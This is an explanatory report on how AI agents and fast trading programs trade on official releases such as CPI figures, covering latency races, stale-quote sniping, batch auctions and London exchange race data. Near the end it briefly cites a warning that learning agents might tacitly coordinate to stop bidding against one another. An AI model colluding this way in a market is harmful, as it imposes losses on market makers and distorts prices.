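# AI agents that trade on official information releases: speed races, market stability and market design

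## Official releases, trading venues and machine readers

Governments and central banks regularly publish information that changes what stocks, bonds and currencies are worth. An official release is information that a public body or office-holder publishes at one moment, such as an inflation figure, an interest-rate decision or a president's post about tariffs. Traders who process a release sooner than others can buy or sell at prices that don't yet reflect it. Computers have done much of this work since the 2000s through high-frequency trading, which is automated trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or microseconds (millionths).

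AI agents are a newer kind of participant. An AI agent is software built on a learned model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading a document and placing an order, without a person approving each step. Most agents now rely on a language model, an AI model that is trained on text and can read and write prose. Their potential gain from a release and the harm they could do depend on how the release reaches the market and how an exchange ranks the orders that follow.

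### From the statistical office to the exchange

The release of the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), the monthly measure of inflation, is typical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, compiles the index. Under its *Release and Dissemination Policy*, the bureau usually announces the dates of its main releases for the following year in the fall, and it publishes its seven principal indicators at 8:30 a.m. Eastern Time. Government rules allow a few people outside the bureau to see the figures earlier. Everyone else can read them on the bureau's website within seconds of the official time.

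Because the release time is known, traders do most of their work beforehand. Data companies collect economists' forecasts and publish the median as the consensus. Prices respond to the surprise, which is traders' term for the gap between the published figure and the consensus. CME Group, the Chicago futures exchange operator, notes in its research on economic data that trading algorithms make this comparison immediately.

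After 8:30 the contest is about latency, the delay between an event and the arrival of a trader's order at the exchange. Part of that delay is the time it takes to fetch the figure. Until 2020, the Department of Labor gave news agencies the data early in a guarded room, or lock-up, and some agencies sold high-speed feeds to traders. The department's closure notice, *Announcing Discontinuation of the DOL Lock-Up Facility for Participating News Media Organizations* (2020), acknowledged that some high-frequency firms might still download the data faster than other people. Location matters too. MNI, a financial news agency, reported in 2021 that its timestamps showed weekly jobless claims reaching Frankfurt and London before Chicago and New York. It attributed this to heavy traffic slowing the American copies of the website while copies elsewhere had spare capacity. MNI was not neutral, because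 it sells data feeds and wanted the lock-ups back, but the mechanism is plausible.

Trading programs also lose time finding a number on a web page designed for human readers. A data vendor extracts the figure and sends it in a short, fixed-format message, so the program can read it from a known position. One such feed in CME Group's *Vendor Directory* is AlphaFlash, an MNI service that runs over fibre-optic links directly into trading algorithms. The directory lists data centres at Aurora near Chicago, Secaucus in New Jersey, Slough near London, and Frankfurt.

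Distance also adds delay. CME's futures trade on computers in Aurora, while Nasdaq's stocks trade on computers in Carteret, New Jersey. Markets Media described a microwave link between the two sites. Microwaves carry less data than fibre, but they travel faster through air than light does through glass, and a price or an inflation figure contains little data. Firms can avoid much of this delay by renting space beside the exchange's computers. WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Brings Event-Driven Analytics Feed to Carteret Co-Lo* describes how Nasdaq also brought a feed of employment, inflation and other economic figures into the Carteret data centre.

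The last step is the decision, which is quick when the release is a single number. The program subtracts the consensus from the figure and sends an order that its owner prepared in advance. Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur (2016), in *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements*, put the latency of the fastest traders at two to three milliseconds, citing earlier work. They examined eighteen kinds of US announcement between 2008 and 2014, using a fund and a futures contract that both track the S&P 500 stock index. On average, prices moved significantly within a tenth of a second.

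The CPI was an exception. Its surprises moved stock prices over the window from five minutes before the release to five minutes after it, but the researchers found no significant reaction in the first ten seconds. They suggested that the figure was not available in machine-readable form or that fast traders did not think it important. That seems to have changed. In an article that CME sponsored and Reuters (2025) carried, inflation surprises had a significant effect on trading volume within the first minute. In the same article, about 20,663 interest-rate futures contracts changed hands in the minute after 8:30 when there was no release or no surprise. A one-standard-deviation surprise in payrolls (the number of jobs added in a month), in either direction, raised that number by 174,173.

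### The order book and the stale quote

Most exchanges match these orders in an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The exchange serves the best price first and, among offers at the same price, the one that arrived earliest. Here is an invented book for a futures contract a moment before 8:30:

| Side | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 300 |
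| Sell | $100.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.98 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.97 | 400 |

The best selling price is $100.01 and the best buying price is $99.99. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Someone who buys 300 contracts at once gets 200 at $100.01 and 100 at $100.02.

Suppose one firm posted both of the best offers, 200 contracts on each side. The firm is a market maker, a trader who posts buying and selling prices and earns the difference. If sellers and buyers fill both offers and the price does not change, the firm makes two cents on each of 200 contracts, or $4.

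Now the inflation figure comes in below the consensus, and the contract is worth $100.07. A move of seven cents on $100 is about the average that Chordia and colleagues measured after announcements. Every selling price in the table is now a stale quote, a price still posted although it no longer reflects public news. Whoever buys the market maker's 200 contracts at $100.01 gains six cents on each, or $12. The market maker loses the same amount and needs three rounds of ordinary business to earn it back. Buying everything on the selling side would gain $43.

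The market maker tries to cancel while other firms try to buy, and the exchange's computer handles their messages one at a time in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, the other firms can no longer buy at the old quote. Otherwise the first firm to arrive gets the trade, and a rival even a microsecond slower misses it. This is a latency race, and traders call taking a stale quote sniping. Market makers also take part in these races. Chordia and colleagues counted about 500 changes to the best quotes for the index fund in the first quarter of a second after a release.

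*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes two ways exchanges can change how traders compete on speed. A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all incoming orders, such as the 350-microsecond delay at the US exchange IEX. A circuit breaker, by contrast, stops or limits trading when prices move beyond a set bound.

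### Three speeds of machine reading

A program that trades on the CPI reads one field in a message, does a subtraction, checks the result against a threshold and sends the order, all in microseconds or milliseconds. Chordia and colleagues cite research that puts a person's reaction time to a single simple signal at about 200 milliseconds, and they conclude that a computer sets the price when a figure comes out.

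Language models take fractions of a second to seconds to respond, because they have to pass the text through a network that may hold billions of numerical parameters and then produce the answer piece by piece. A one-word verdict on a short statement can take well under a second, but a long document or an answer that the model reasons through first takes longer. These are rough orders of magnitude, not timings from a trading desk. Software that turned news into trading signals existed before today's language models. Chordia and colleagues mention one commercial service, RavenPack, with a latency of 300 milliseconds, which is at least a hundred times slower than the fastest traders.

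Agents that do research before they trade take minutes to place an order. After a court ruling on import duties, for example, an agent might read the opinion, work out which companies pay the duties, look up how much each one imports, check which share prices have already moved and then place an order. Each step takes one or more calls to a model or a database, and the agent can return to an earlier step if a result is surprising.

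So large language models do not compete in the fastest trading. When the news is a single number, they have nothing to interpret, and their delay reduces the possible profit. In Chordia and colleagues' sample, the first two seconds accounted for 78% of the ten-second price move in the fund and 84% in the futures. A model that took two seconds to process the number would have missed all but about a fifth of the move, before trading costs. It could still help the day before by writing the fast program or choosing its thresholds.

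Fixed programs are better suited to economic figures than to prose, because the figures arrive at a known time, in machine-readable form, and the surprise is easy to calculate. The minutes of a central bank meeting have a scheduled time but no single number to compare with a forecast. A speech, a court ruling or a two-hundred-page regulatory report may have neither, and a president's post can come at any hour, before market makers have had a chance to withdraw their quotes. A program that searches for the word "raise" will misread a sentence saying that the committee saw no reason to raise rates, while a language model will usually interpret it correctly. A model that takes two seconds to read a document is very fast if the rest of the market needs several minutes.

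Language models open these releases to fast trading, but the advantage lasts only while few firms have it. Once many firms use similar models, they race each other again, over seconds instead of microseconds. Many releases also contain material for both fixed programs and language models. The CPI report has a headline figure that fixed programs can read, followed by pages of detail in which a language model may find that one odd component explains the surprise.

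### How far agents trade today

The available accounts suggest that trading firms still do not use AI agents to place orders. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", but that this could change quickly.

Her evidence was a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members are market participants. *AI in Trading* (2026) reports that AI is most commonly used in trading as an input to a larger conventional system. For example, a model forecasts prices and volumes, and an ordinary algorithm uses the forecasts to split a large order into small ones. Human traders supervise the system and can step in. The review found no full autonomy in current practice. As far as FMSB understood, generative AI, which includes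 language models, was not being used in direct trading, though firms were exploring trading bots that carry out sequences of tasks on a person's behalf. These findings came from discussions with FMSB members, who have reason to give a reassuring account and little reason to describe a profitable new method.

Seers, reporting on the speech for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, gave a much higher figure, writing that 52% of finance firms "are already using agentic AI". The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It covers use in any business function, from customer support to software development, so it does not measure use in trading. It also combines the 29% of firms that were running pilots with the 23% that had gone further. The university's own summary, Cambridge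 Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), uses the more careful wording "already experimenting with".

The centre surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The results also need some caution because participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and 37% of them had no more than about 50 employees. The report lists trading and portfolio work separately, and about 40% of the firms that answered had at least begun to pilot AI for it. That figure covers AI of every kind, including statistical methods much older than language models.

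Reports from the autumn of 2026 are consistent with Breeden. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, advised readers to be sceptical of claims of AI adoption because the industry has no clear definition to measure them against. In November, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, also for Risk.net, reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. The traders have a stake in that view, and relationships matter more in a deal negotiated by phone than in an anonymous order book at 8:30. A week later, Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in a survey had generative AI in production. That is substantial use,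 but the firms may be using it to draft research notes rather than place orders.

None of these sources counts orders, so they cannot show what share of the trading after a release comes from AI agents. The standards board looked only at wholesale markets, so it left out private investors who connect an agent to a brokerage account.

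## Models of the speed race and of batch auctions

Much of the theory of races for stale quotes goes back to the model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015). The paper uses the model to argue that exchanges should replace the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions. It mainly considers news that comes from a price move in another market. For example, when S&P 500 futures move in Chicago, a fund that tracks the same index is briefly mispriced in New York. The model fits an official release just as well, because everyone is supposed to receive the same figure at the same moment.

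### The race for a stale quote

The model has one share traded on one exchange. The share's value is public and constant except for occasional jumps, up or down, at random times. Investors also arrive at random times, and each wants to buy or sell one unit immediately at the best available price. The other traders are N trading firms, which have no use for the share itself. They all see every jump at the same instant and react equally fast. One firm acts as market maker, offering to buy at half a spread below the current value and to sell at half a spread above it, while the other N − 1 wait for a jump.

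A jump larger than half the spread makes one of the two quotes stale and starts a latency race. The maker's cancellation and the orders of N − 1 rivals reach the exchange together, so chance decides which message it handles first. The maker cancels in time with probability 1/N, and a rival trades at the old price with probability (N − 1)/N.

The equilibrium needs five symbols:

- s is the bid-ask spread, so the maker earns s/2 from each investor.
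- λ_invest is the average number of investors who arrive per unit of time.
- λ_jump is the average number of jumps per unit of time.
- J is the size of a jump.
- L(s) is the average prize per jump. It equals Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2], the chance that a jump exceeds half the spread times the average amount by which it does so.

Per unit of time, the maker expects to earn λ_invest · s/2 from investors and to lose λ_jump · L(s) · (N − 1)/N to snipers. Each sniper expects to gain λ_jump · L(s)/N. Any firm can switch roles, so in equilibrium both roles must pay the same. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

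λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · L(s)

The left side is the maker's income from ordinary investors and the right side is the total prize from sniping. The number of firms drops out because adding rivals has two effects that cancel. The maker loses more races, but it also gives up less by not being a sniper itself.

Take a share worth $100.00, with 1,000 shares on offer at $100.01, and let news lift its value to $100.10. Five firms, including the maker, are equally fast. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares gains nine cents on each, or $90. A rival gets there first four times in five, so the maker's expected loss is $72 and each of the four rivals expects to gain $18. Other numbers of firms divide the same $90 differently:

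| Equally fast firms | Chance that a rival is first | Maker's expected loss | Each rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 5 | 4/5 | $72.00 | $18.00 |
| 10 | 9/10 | $81.00 | $9.00 |
| 50 | 49/50 | $88.20 | $1.80 |

An investor who trades 1,000 shares at a one-cent half-spread pays the maker $10. If nine such orders arrive for every ten-cent jump, the maker takes in $90, as the equation requires. It loses $72 of that to snipers and keeps $18, the same amount each rival earns.

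Suppose now that speed is no longer free, and that each firm spends $18 per jump on fast data, microwave links and rented space beside the exchange. The five firms spend $90 in total, and none makes a profit. If speed were cheaper, more firms would enter until total spending again reached $90. Investors ultimately pay for all of this spending through the spread.

All five firms would do better if they scrapped the equipment and kept $18 each. But any one of them could then spend $18 and win every race, so an agreement to do this would not last. A general upgrade does not end the race either, because each firm is paying to see public news before the others. When every firm moves from milliseconds to microseconds, each still wins one race in five, and the prize is as large as before because it depends on the jumps and the quotes, not on the firms' reaction times.

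The same equation explains why quotes thin out before a scheduled release. In the minute before an inflation figure is published, a jump is nearly certain and few investors want to trade. With one investor order per ten-cent jump instead of nine, the half-spread has to be five cents. A president's post comes without warning, so the market maker has to charge a little for that risk all day.

Sniping also makes large orders more expensive. Suppose only one investor in nine wants 2,000 shares and the rest want 1,000. A second block of 1,000 shares then earns the market maker a ninth as much income from investors as the first, but snipers are just as likely to take it. By the same arithmetic, the maker must charge $100.05 a share for the second block.

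### The same news in a batch auction

Suppose the exchange now runs a frequent batch auction every tenth of a second and keeps orders hidden until each interval ends. The clearing price is the one at which buyers want to buy as many shares as sellers want to sell. If several buyers bid that price and there are too few shares, the exchange divides the shares among them regardless of who bid first.

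Suppose the same news arrives while the maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01, and the maker reacts 100 microseconds more slowly than its rivals. In the continuous market, it loses every race. In an auction held every 100 milliseconds, it can usually cancel before the interval ends. Its slower reaction matters only if the news arrives in a particular 100-microsecond window before the close, which happens about once in a thousand times.

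Even then the maker loses little or nothing. The four rivals all want the 1,000 shares, but the first to arrive no longer gets them. A firm that bids $100.02 loses to one that bids $100.03, so the rivals bid the price up to $100.09 or $100.10. At $100.10 the maker sells the shares for what they are worth, which removes the expected loss of $72 and the reason to pay for the equipment.

In so bare a model the spread then shrinks to nothing, since the maker has no other costs. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, add traders who have private information. The spread in a continuous market then has to satisfy

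λ_invest · s/2 = (λ_public + λ_private) · L(s)

where λ_public counts jumps that everyone sees and λ_private counts jumps that only one informed trader sees. Batching removes λ_public from the equation and leaves λ_private. The maker still loses to people who know something it does not.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that the deeper order book under batching would probably also make small flash crashes less likely. This is plausible, since a large order moves the price less when the book is deep, but they offered it as an inference rather than a result of the model.

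### Scheduled and unscheduled news

Batching raises the question of how often to hold the auctions. Du and Zhu (2017), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, judged trading frequency by how well trading moves an asset to the people who value it most. They left out sniping and the cost of speed.

Their model has at least three traders who meet in a sequence of auctions, one every Δ units of time. Each trader learns something about the asset's value and also has personal reasons to hold more or less of it. Traders know that a large order moves the price against them, so they split their orders across auctions. More frequent auctions let them respond sooner to news but also encourage more splitting.

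Splitting trades across auctions does more harm than the extra auctions do good, as long as no news arrives between auctions. Suppose there are ten traders with no private information about the asset and a one-in-ten chance that it pays out before the next auction. By Du and Zhu's formulas, a trader with an unwanted position still holds two-thirds of it after one auction. If the exchange holds auctions twice as often, the trader still holds 81% after the first and 66% after the second. The remaining position is nearly the same size, but the trader has held more of it in the meantime, and the total cost of unwanted holdings rises by about 22%.

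For news that arrives on a fixed schedule, they prove that the best auction frequency is never higher than the frequency of the news. If all traders start out alike, the two frequencies are equal, because one auction immediately after each piece of news lets everyone respond promptly, and another auction before the next piece only encourages traders to split their orders.

Unscheduled news changes the answer, because an exchange cannot place its auctions right after events that it cannot foresee. If news arrives at random at an average rate µ, the best number of auctions per unit of time is at least

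(nα/2 − 1/3) · µ

Here n is the number of traders, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is lower when some traders know more than others about the asset's value. With 1,000 traders and α = 1, there should be at least about 500 auctions for each piece of news.

Du and Zhu calculated the auction frequency this implies for actual markets. The main S&P 500 futures contract had an average of 9,840 active clearing accounts a day. If news is measured by relevant Reuters articles, about 163 a day, the best frequency is 9.7 auctions per second. If every change in the transaction price counts as news, it is 1,944 per second. The article count misses news that no article reports, and the price-change count is probably too high because it includes every bounce between the best bid and the best offer. The best frequency is much lower for thinly traded shares. A stock near the bottom of their sample, with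 about 42 traders a day, would do best with roughly one auction every three minutes. Du and Zhu advise readers to trust only the orders of magnitude.

An exchange can apply the model's result for scheduled news by timing an auction to the release. The Consumer Price Index comes out at 8:30, so an auction just after 8:30 can bring together the orders that everyone sends in response. That monthly auction would not be enough on its own, because the model also counts changes in what traders want to hold as news, and such changes happen all day. An exchange cannot time an auction this way for a president's post or a court ruling with no announced hour. For those, the model supports auctions many times a second in large markets, and the interval of a tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggested is close to the lower of the two futures estimates.

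The traders in this model are all equally fast. Du and Zhu also discuss markets in which some traders can take part in every auction and others in only one a second. Holding ten auctions a second then splits the slower traders into small groups, and each group moves the price more than the whole would. In simplified calculations, the fast traders prefer auctions so frequent that they face one slow trader at a time, while the slow traders prefer to trade together. An AI agent that needs a second for each decision would be one of the slow traders.

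### Objections to batching

Aldridge objects that batching delays price discovery, the process by which trading brings information into prices. No trade takes place between auctions, so news that arrives just after one auction can't affect trade prices until the next. With an auction every tenth of a second, the wait averages 50 milliseconds, about a quarter of a person's simple reaction time. This delay matters little to an investor, but it matters more to a firm that hedges on another market that trades continuously, because prices there move while the firm waits.

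Long batch intervals leave prices out of date, while very short ones bring back some of the race, so Aldridge describes the total cost as U-shaped in the interval's length. Budish and colleagues suggested one second in a 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the published article. Fricke and Gerig (2015), in *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, find that the best interval depends on how volatile the security is, how heavily it trades and how closely its value follows that of other securities. Volatility and trading both rise sharply at a release, so an interval that suits quiet periods may be wrong then.

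In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2021), faster trading brings more snipers into each auction, where they bid against one another and the spread narrows. A longer auction interval has the same effect, so an exchange whose traders are fast doesn't need as long an interval.

Aldridge also objects that batch auctions produce the lowest total welfare in simulations with 20,000 traders. Welfare is 52% higher on a lit exchange, where everyone can see the order book, and 17% higher still in a dark pool, which hides the book until it reports a trade. The traders differ in how impatient they are. A batch auction makes even the most impatient wait half the interval between auctions on average, and only 39.9% take part, compared with 43.6% on the lit exchange and 46.1% in the dark pool.

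This ranking is consistent with Budish and colleagues' argument, because it applies when there is no speed race, and batching is meant to end that race. The ranking also depends on how much traders lose by waiting. A pension fund that buys shares over a whole day loses almost nothing by waiting 50 milliseconds. Aldridge presents the ranking as a refinement of the case for batching and limits it to markets where traders arrive at a moderate rate. Together, the objections are strong against auctions held minutes apart in an active market but weak against auctions held every tenth of a second. Even for thin markets, it is unclear whether slow auctions are better. Du and Zhu's calculations favour them for small companies, but according to Aldridge, smaller stocks in Taiwan gained most when the exchange there stopped using auctions.

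### Why exchanges keep the continuous book

Budish, Lee and Shim modelled why the large US stock exchanges have not offered batch auctions, even though an exchange should be able to win business by offering them if batching would save investors money.

Any US exchange can trade any listed stock, and brokers can easily compare prices on all of them. An exchange that raises its trading fee therefore loses its orders, and competition has pushed the average fee down to about $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. But each exchange is the only seller of fast access to its own market, because a computer beside Nasdaq's machines is useless in a race at the New York Stock Exchange. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from fast data and computer space in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees, and perhaps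 $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. In the example above, the exchanges would collect part of the $90 that firms spend on each jump.

If one exchange switches to batch auctions, its market makers no longer lose to snipers, so they quote better prices and brokers send their orders there. In the model, the exchange wins all the trading and can charge a fee up to roughly the amount it saves investors. Because brokers search every exchange anyway, it avoids a problem that often makes new trading venues fail, in which buyers and sellers each wait for the other side to come first.

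When a second exchange copies the first, competition drives the new fee back to zero and neither exchange can sell speed any more, so all the exchanges end up worse off than before. Exchanges that foresee this can keep the continuous book for years, because each expects the others to follow if it switches. Budish, Lee and Shim conclude that regulators need not make batching compulsory. A temporary exclusive right for the first exchange to adopt it, or help with the cost and risk of entry, could be enough.

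The model is tailored to US stocks, but futures are also heavily traded on inflation figures. CME's futures contracts do not trade on rival exchanges, so no competitor can take their volume by introducing batch auctions, and CME need not fear imitation if it introduces them itself. The stock-market model does not settle whether CME would earn more from a safer market than from selling speed.

### AI traders and what prices reveal

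All of these models assume that traders know what the news means. Research on price informativeness, which is how much a price reveals about an asset's value, deals with the earlier step of gathering information. Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, found that faster machines narrow the bid-ask spread but make prices less informative. Well-informed traders have less time to trade before the machines react, so they have less reason to gather information.

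Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, finds a related trade-off for AI that reads well rather than fast. In this model every investor has the same public record of past prices, company payouts and economic indicators, and each also has a private clue, such as a conversation with a supplier. Better AI finds more in the public record. In the simplest version, a change of one unit in the clue changes the investor's position by

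β / (γ · v)

where β is how far the clue moves the investor's forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. An AI that can already infer most of what the supplier would say makes β smaller. It also makes v smaller, which encourages larger positions, but Shimao proves that under the model's conditions the first effect wins when the AI is first deployed. Investors trade less on what they alone know, and less of it reaches the price.

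In a numerical example, the precision with which prices reveal private news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives, and to 2.07 after investors retrain their systems on the new prices. Investors who never upgraded can add to the fall, because they also retrain on prices changed by other people's AI. But the price becomes more useful to anyone who cannot analyse the public record well, because it now contains some of the AI's analysis. In the same kind of market, such an observer gains about 36% more information from the price, while an advanced observer gains about 13% less.

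Shimao found the same pattern, with smaller changes, when neural networks learned to trade from simulated data. An investor's benefit from upgrading to the stronger model fell by 44% as others adopted it, because the price already reflected part of what the upgrade would have found. In the speed race, a slower firm gains nothing from a rival's equipment, so the pressure to match it never eases. Spending on better reading may therefore level off sooner than spending on speed.

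Two tests outside the simulated markets gave results in the same direction. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings results of US companies, adding current market data reduced the forecast error of a simple statistical model by 0.60% and that of a richer one by 0.14%. Shimao also gave two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same anonymous company data and varied a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. With past stock returns included, the newer model moved its forecast about 6% less in response to that estimate. The difference is small, the test covered 50 cases, and neither model was trading. The theory has no order book, latency or market maker, so it describes the information in prices after traders have acted, not the first seconds after a release.

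### Agents that differ in interpretation

Budish, Cramton and Shim's argument for batch auctions depends on all traders seeing the same jump in an asset's value. This holds when an inflation figure is released. When a court publishes a ruling on import duties, everyone gets the text at once, but for a while only one agent may understand which companies gain. That understanding is private information, even though the ruling is public.

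The earlier example shows how much this weakens batching. There are still nine investor orders for every ten-cent jump, but now a fraction p of the jumps come from news that only one agent understands at first. On a continuous exchange, the half-spread is one cent for any p. In a batch auction, the maker loses money only on that fraction of jumps, so the half-spread h, in dollars, solves 9h = p(0.10 − h). It is zero if p is zero, about 0.53 cents if p is one half, and one cent if p is one, which is no better than the continuous exchange. The agent that understands the ruling faces no rival bids and buys all 1,000 shares at about $100.01.

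When agents differ in how accurately they read a release, a batch auction only partly protects market makers. Suppose the shares are worth $100.10 and four agents value them at $100.10, $100.06, $100.04 and $99.95. The most accurate agent needs to bid only just above $100.06, so a maker who has not cancelled loses about $40 instead of $90. If all four agents run similar models and make the same mistake, they bid the price up to the same wrong value. The maker profits from their error, but the auction publishes a wrong price that looks like a consensus.

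The right interval between auctions also changes. An interval of a tenth of a second makes microsecond differences in speed harmless, but it doesn't help when an agent reads a statement in one second and the market maker's model needs three, because about twenty auctions take place in between. An interval of several seconds would let more readers finish and bid against one another, as in the model of Haas and colleagues, but it would also delay all other trading. For a central bank statement with a known release time, an exchange could hold a single longer auction and then return to its usual schedule. Du and Zhu's result for scheduled news supports this, provided the auction takes place after most traders have read the statement, not just after its publication. There is no good moment to lengthen the interval for a post that arrives without warning.

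Getting a number to the exchange a microsecond earlier is worth almost nothing to anyone but the winner. Correctly interpreting a ruling, however, improves prices, at least for people who could not have interpreted it themselves, so firms' spending on better interpretation is not pure waste, even when part of the return comes from trading against stale quotes.

Batching also relies on rivals bidding against one another. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, warn that agents which learn from experience may discover what a market's rules reward, including delay and mild competition. They do not model this, but in the example, if the four rivals learned to stop bidding at $100.02, a maker who had not cancelled in time would lose $80 instead of nothing.

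## What market records show about races and reactions to news

The sniping model predicts that several firms will send orders for the same stale quote and that all but one will fail. For years researchers could not check this directly, because exchanges publish only the messages that change the order book. Failed orders do not change it, so public data include the winner's trade but not the other firms' attempts.

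### Races on the London Stock Exchange

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) uses a fuller record. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. These messages, about 2.2 billion in total, include the exchange's replies to traders who arrived too late.

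A trader trying to take a stale quote usually sends an immediate-or-cancel order, which the exchange either fills at once or cancels. If someone else has already taken the quote, the exchange replies that the order has expired. If a market maker tries to withdraw a quote that has just traded, the exchange replies that it is too late to cancel. A single clock, accurate to a microsecond, timestamped all these messages at the outer edge of the exchange's network, so the researchers could see whose message arrived first.

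They counted a race when messages met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one tried to take the quote, and the others tried either to take it or to cancel it.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the later sender could not have been responding to the earlier one.

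The exchange typically needed about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 to respond. So two messages less than about 179 microseconds apart must both be reactions to something earlier. The researchers calculated this limit separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed that close together. The average race lasted 79 microseconds from the first success to the first failure, and the most common gap was between 5 and 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost because another happened to pass through the exchange's computers slightly faster. Races in a typical FTSE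 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

Six firms won 82% of the races, and the top three won about 55%. The same six also sent most of the losing messages, as one would expect if nearly equal competitors take turns winning. Firms trading against a quote won about 90% of the races, and market makers protecting themselves by cancelling their quotes won the rest. Quotes from firms outside the top six accounted for 58% of the shares traded in races, but those firms tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races in which their quotes were at stake.

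In the worked example with five equally fast firms, the market maker escaped the snipers in one race in five. A slow market maker never escapes them, but Aquilina and colleagues show that it can still break even at the same spread. For every price jump, it would take in $90 from investors and lose all of it to snipers, while a fast market maker would keep $18. In much of the racing in London, a few very fast firms traded against slower ones in this way.

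### What the races cost

The average race was worth just over half a tick (the smallest possible price move), or about £2. The researchers calculated this by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer ten seconds later. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money after one second. Some races evidently start from signals that are only right most of the time, whereas the basic model assumes that everyone knows the new value exactly.

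Total race profits were 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. They were 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, which ultimately bears the cost. The money came from market makers' losses in races. After allowing for price moves in the following ten seconds, market makers lost 1.83 basis points on trades in races and earned 0.23 on other trades.

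The estimated effect on spreads comes from the equations for continuous and batch markets in the previous section. Race profits measure the losses that batching would remove, so

reduction in trading cost = race profits ÷ spread paid outside races

Both terms are in pounds, or equivalently in basis points of trading outside races. The effective spread, the distance between the price an investor pays and the midpoint, was just over 3 basis points. Dividing 0.53 by about 3.2 gives a reduction of 17%.

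This result depends heavily on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race:

| Longest gap between messages | Share of trading in races | Race profits, basis points of all trading | Estimated cut in trading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 9.8% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds on average | 21.5% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 34.9% | 0.60 | 28% |
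| 3 milliseconds | 43.7% | 0.74 | 42% |

The longer windows include firms that are sophisticated but not among the fastest. They may also include traders who were responding to the first message, so the researchers preferred the shorter limit. The 17% is calculated from a model, since London did not switch to batch auctions during the sample period. It rests on the assumptions that investors would trade as before and that the minimum price step would not stop spreads from narrowing.

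Aquilina and colleagues estimated race profits at about £60 million a year in UK shares. They then applied the London rate to share trading elsewhere and estimated roughly $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. The UK figure has far better support, because the global estimate ignores differences between countries' markets. The global estimate also excludes futures, bonds and currencies, where much of the trading on economic releases takes place.

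### Races that the London data cannot explain or detect

The messages do not show what set off a race. In about 14% of races, the best price in the same share had changed in the previous 100 microseconds, so a new order in the book may have been the trigger. Most of the others probably began with something outside that share's order book, such as a move in index futures or in the same share on another exchange. The researchers left sorting the races by cause to later work, so this study cannot be used to count how many began with an official release.

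Scheduled announcements probably trigger only a small proportion of races directly, because a race a minute in each large stock is far more than they could produce. Releases may still matter on certain days, because the number of races across all 350 stocks ranged from 48,000 to 144,000 a day and profits rose with both trading volume and volatility.

A regulator who repeated the London study today could miss races between language models, because the method needs a loser whose message arrives within microseconds of the winner's. If one agent takes 1.2 seconds to process a court ruling and another takes 1.9, the price will already have moved when the second finishes, so it may never send an order. Such races would leave almost no failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which a firm detects a signal slightly late and decides not to compete. Their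 sample is also from 2015, before firms had language models capable of interpreting such documents.

### The first seconds after an economic release

*Speed, algorithmic trading, and market quality around macroeconomic news announcements* (Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns, 2014) calculates what a trader in an S&P 500 fund would have earned by acting on US economic news after different delays. A delay of 300 milliseconds or more significantly reduced the return. The commercial news-reading service mentioned earlier has a latency of about 300 milliseconds, and most language models are slower.

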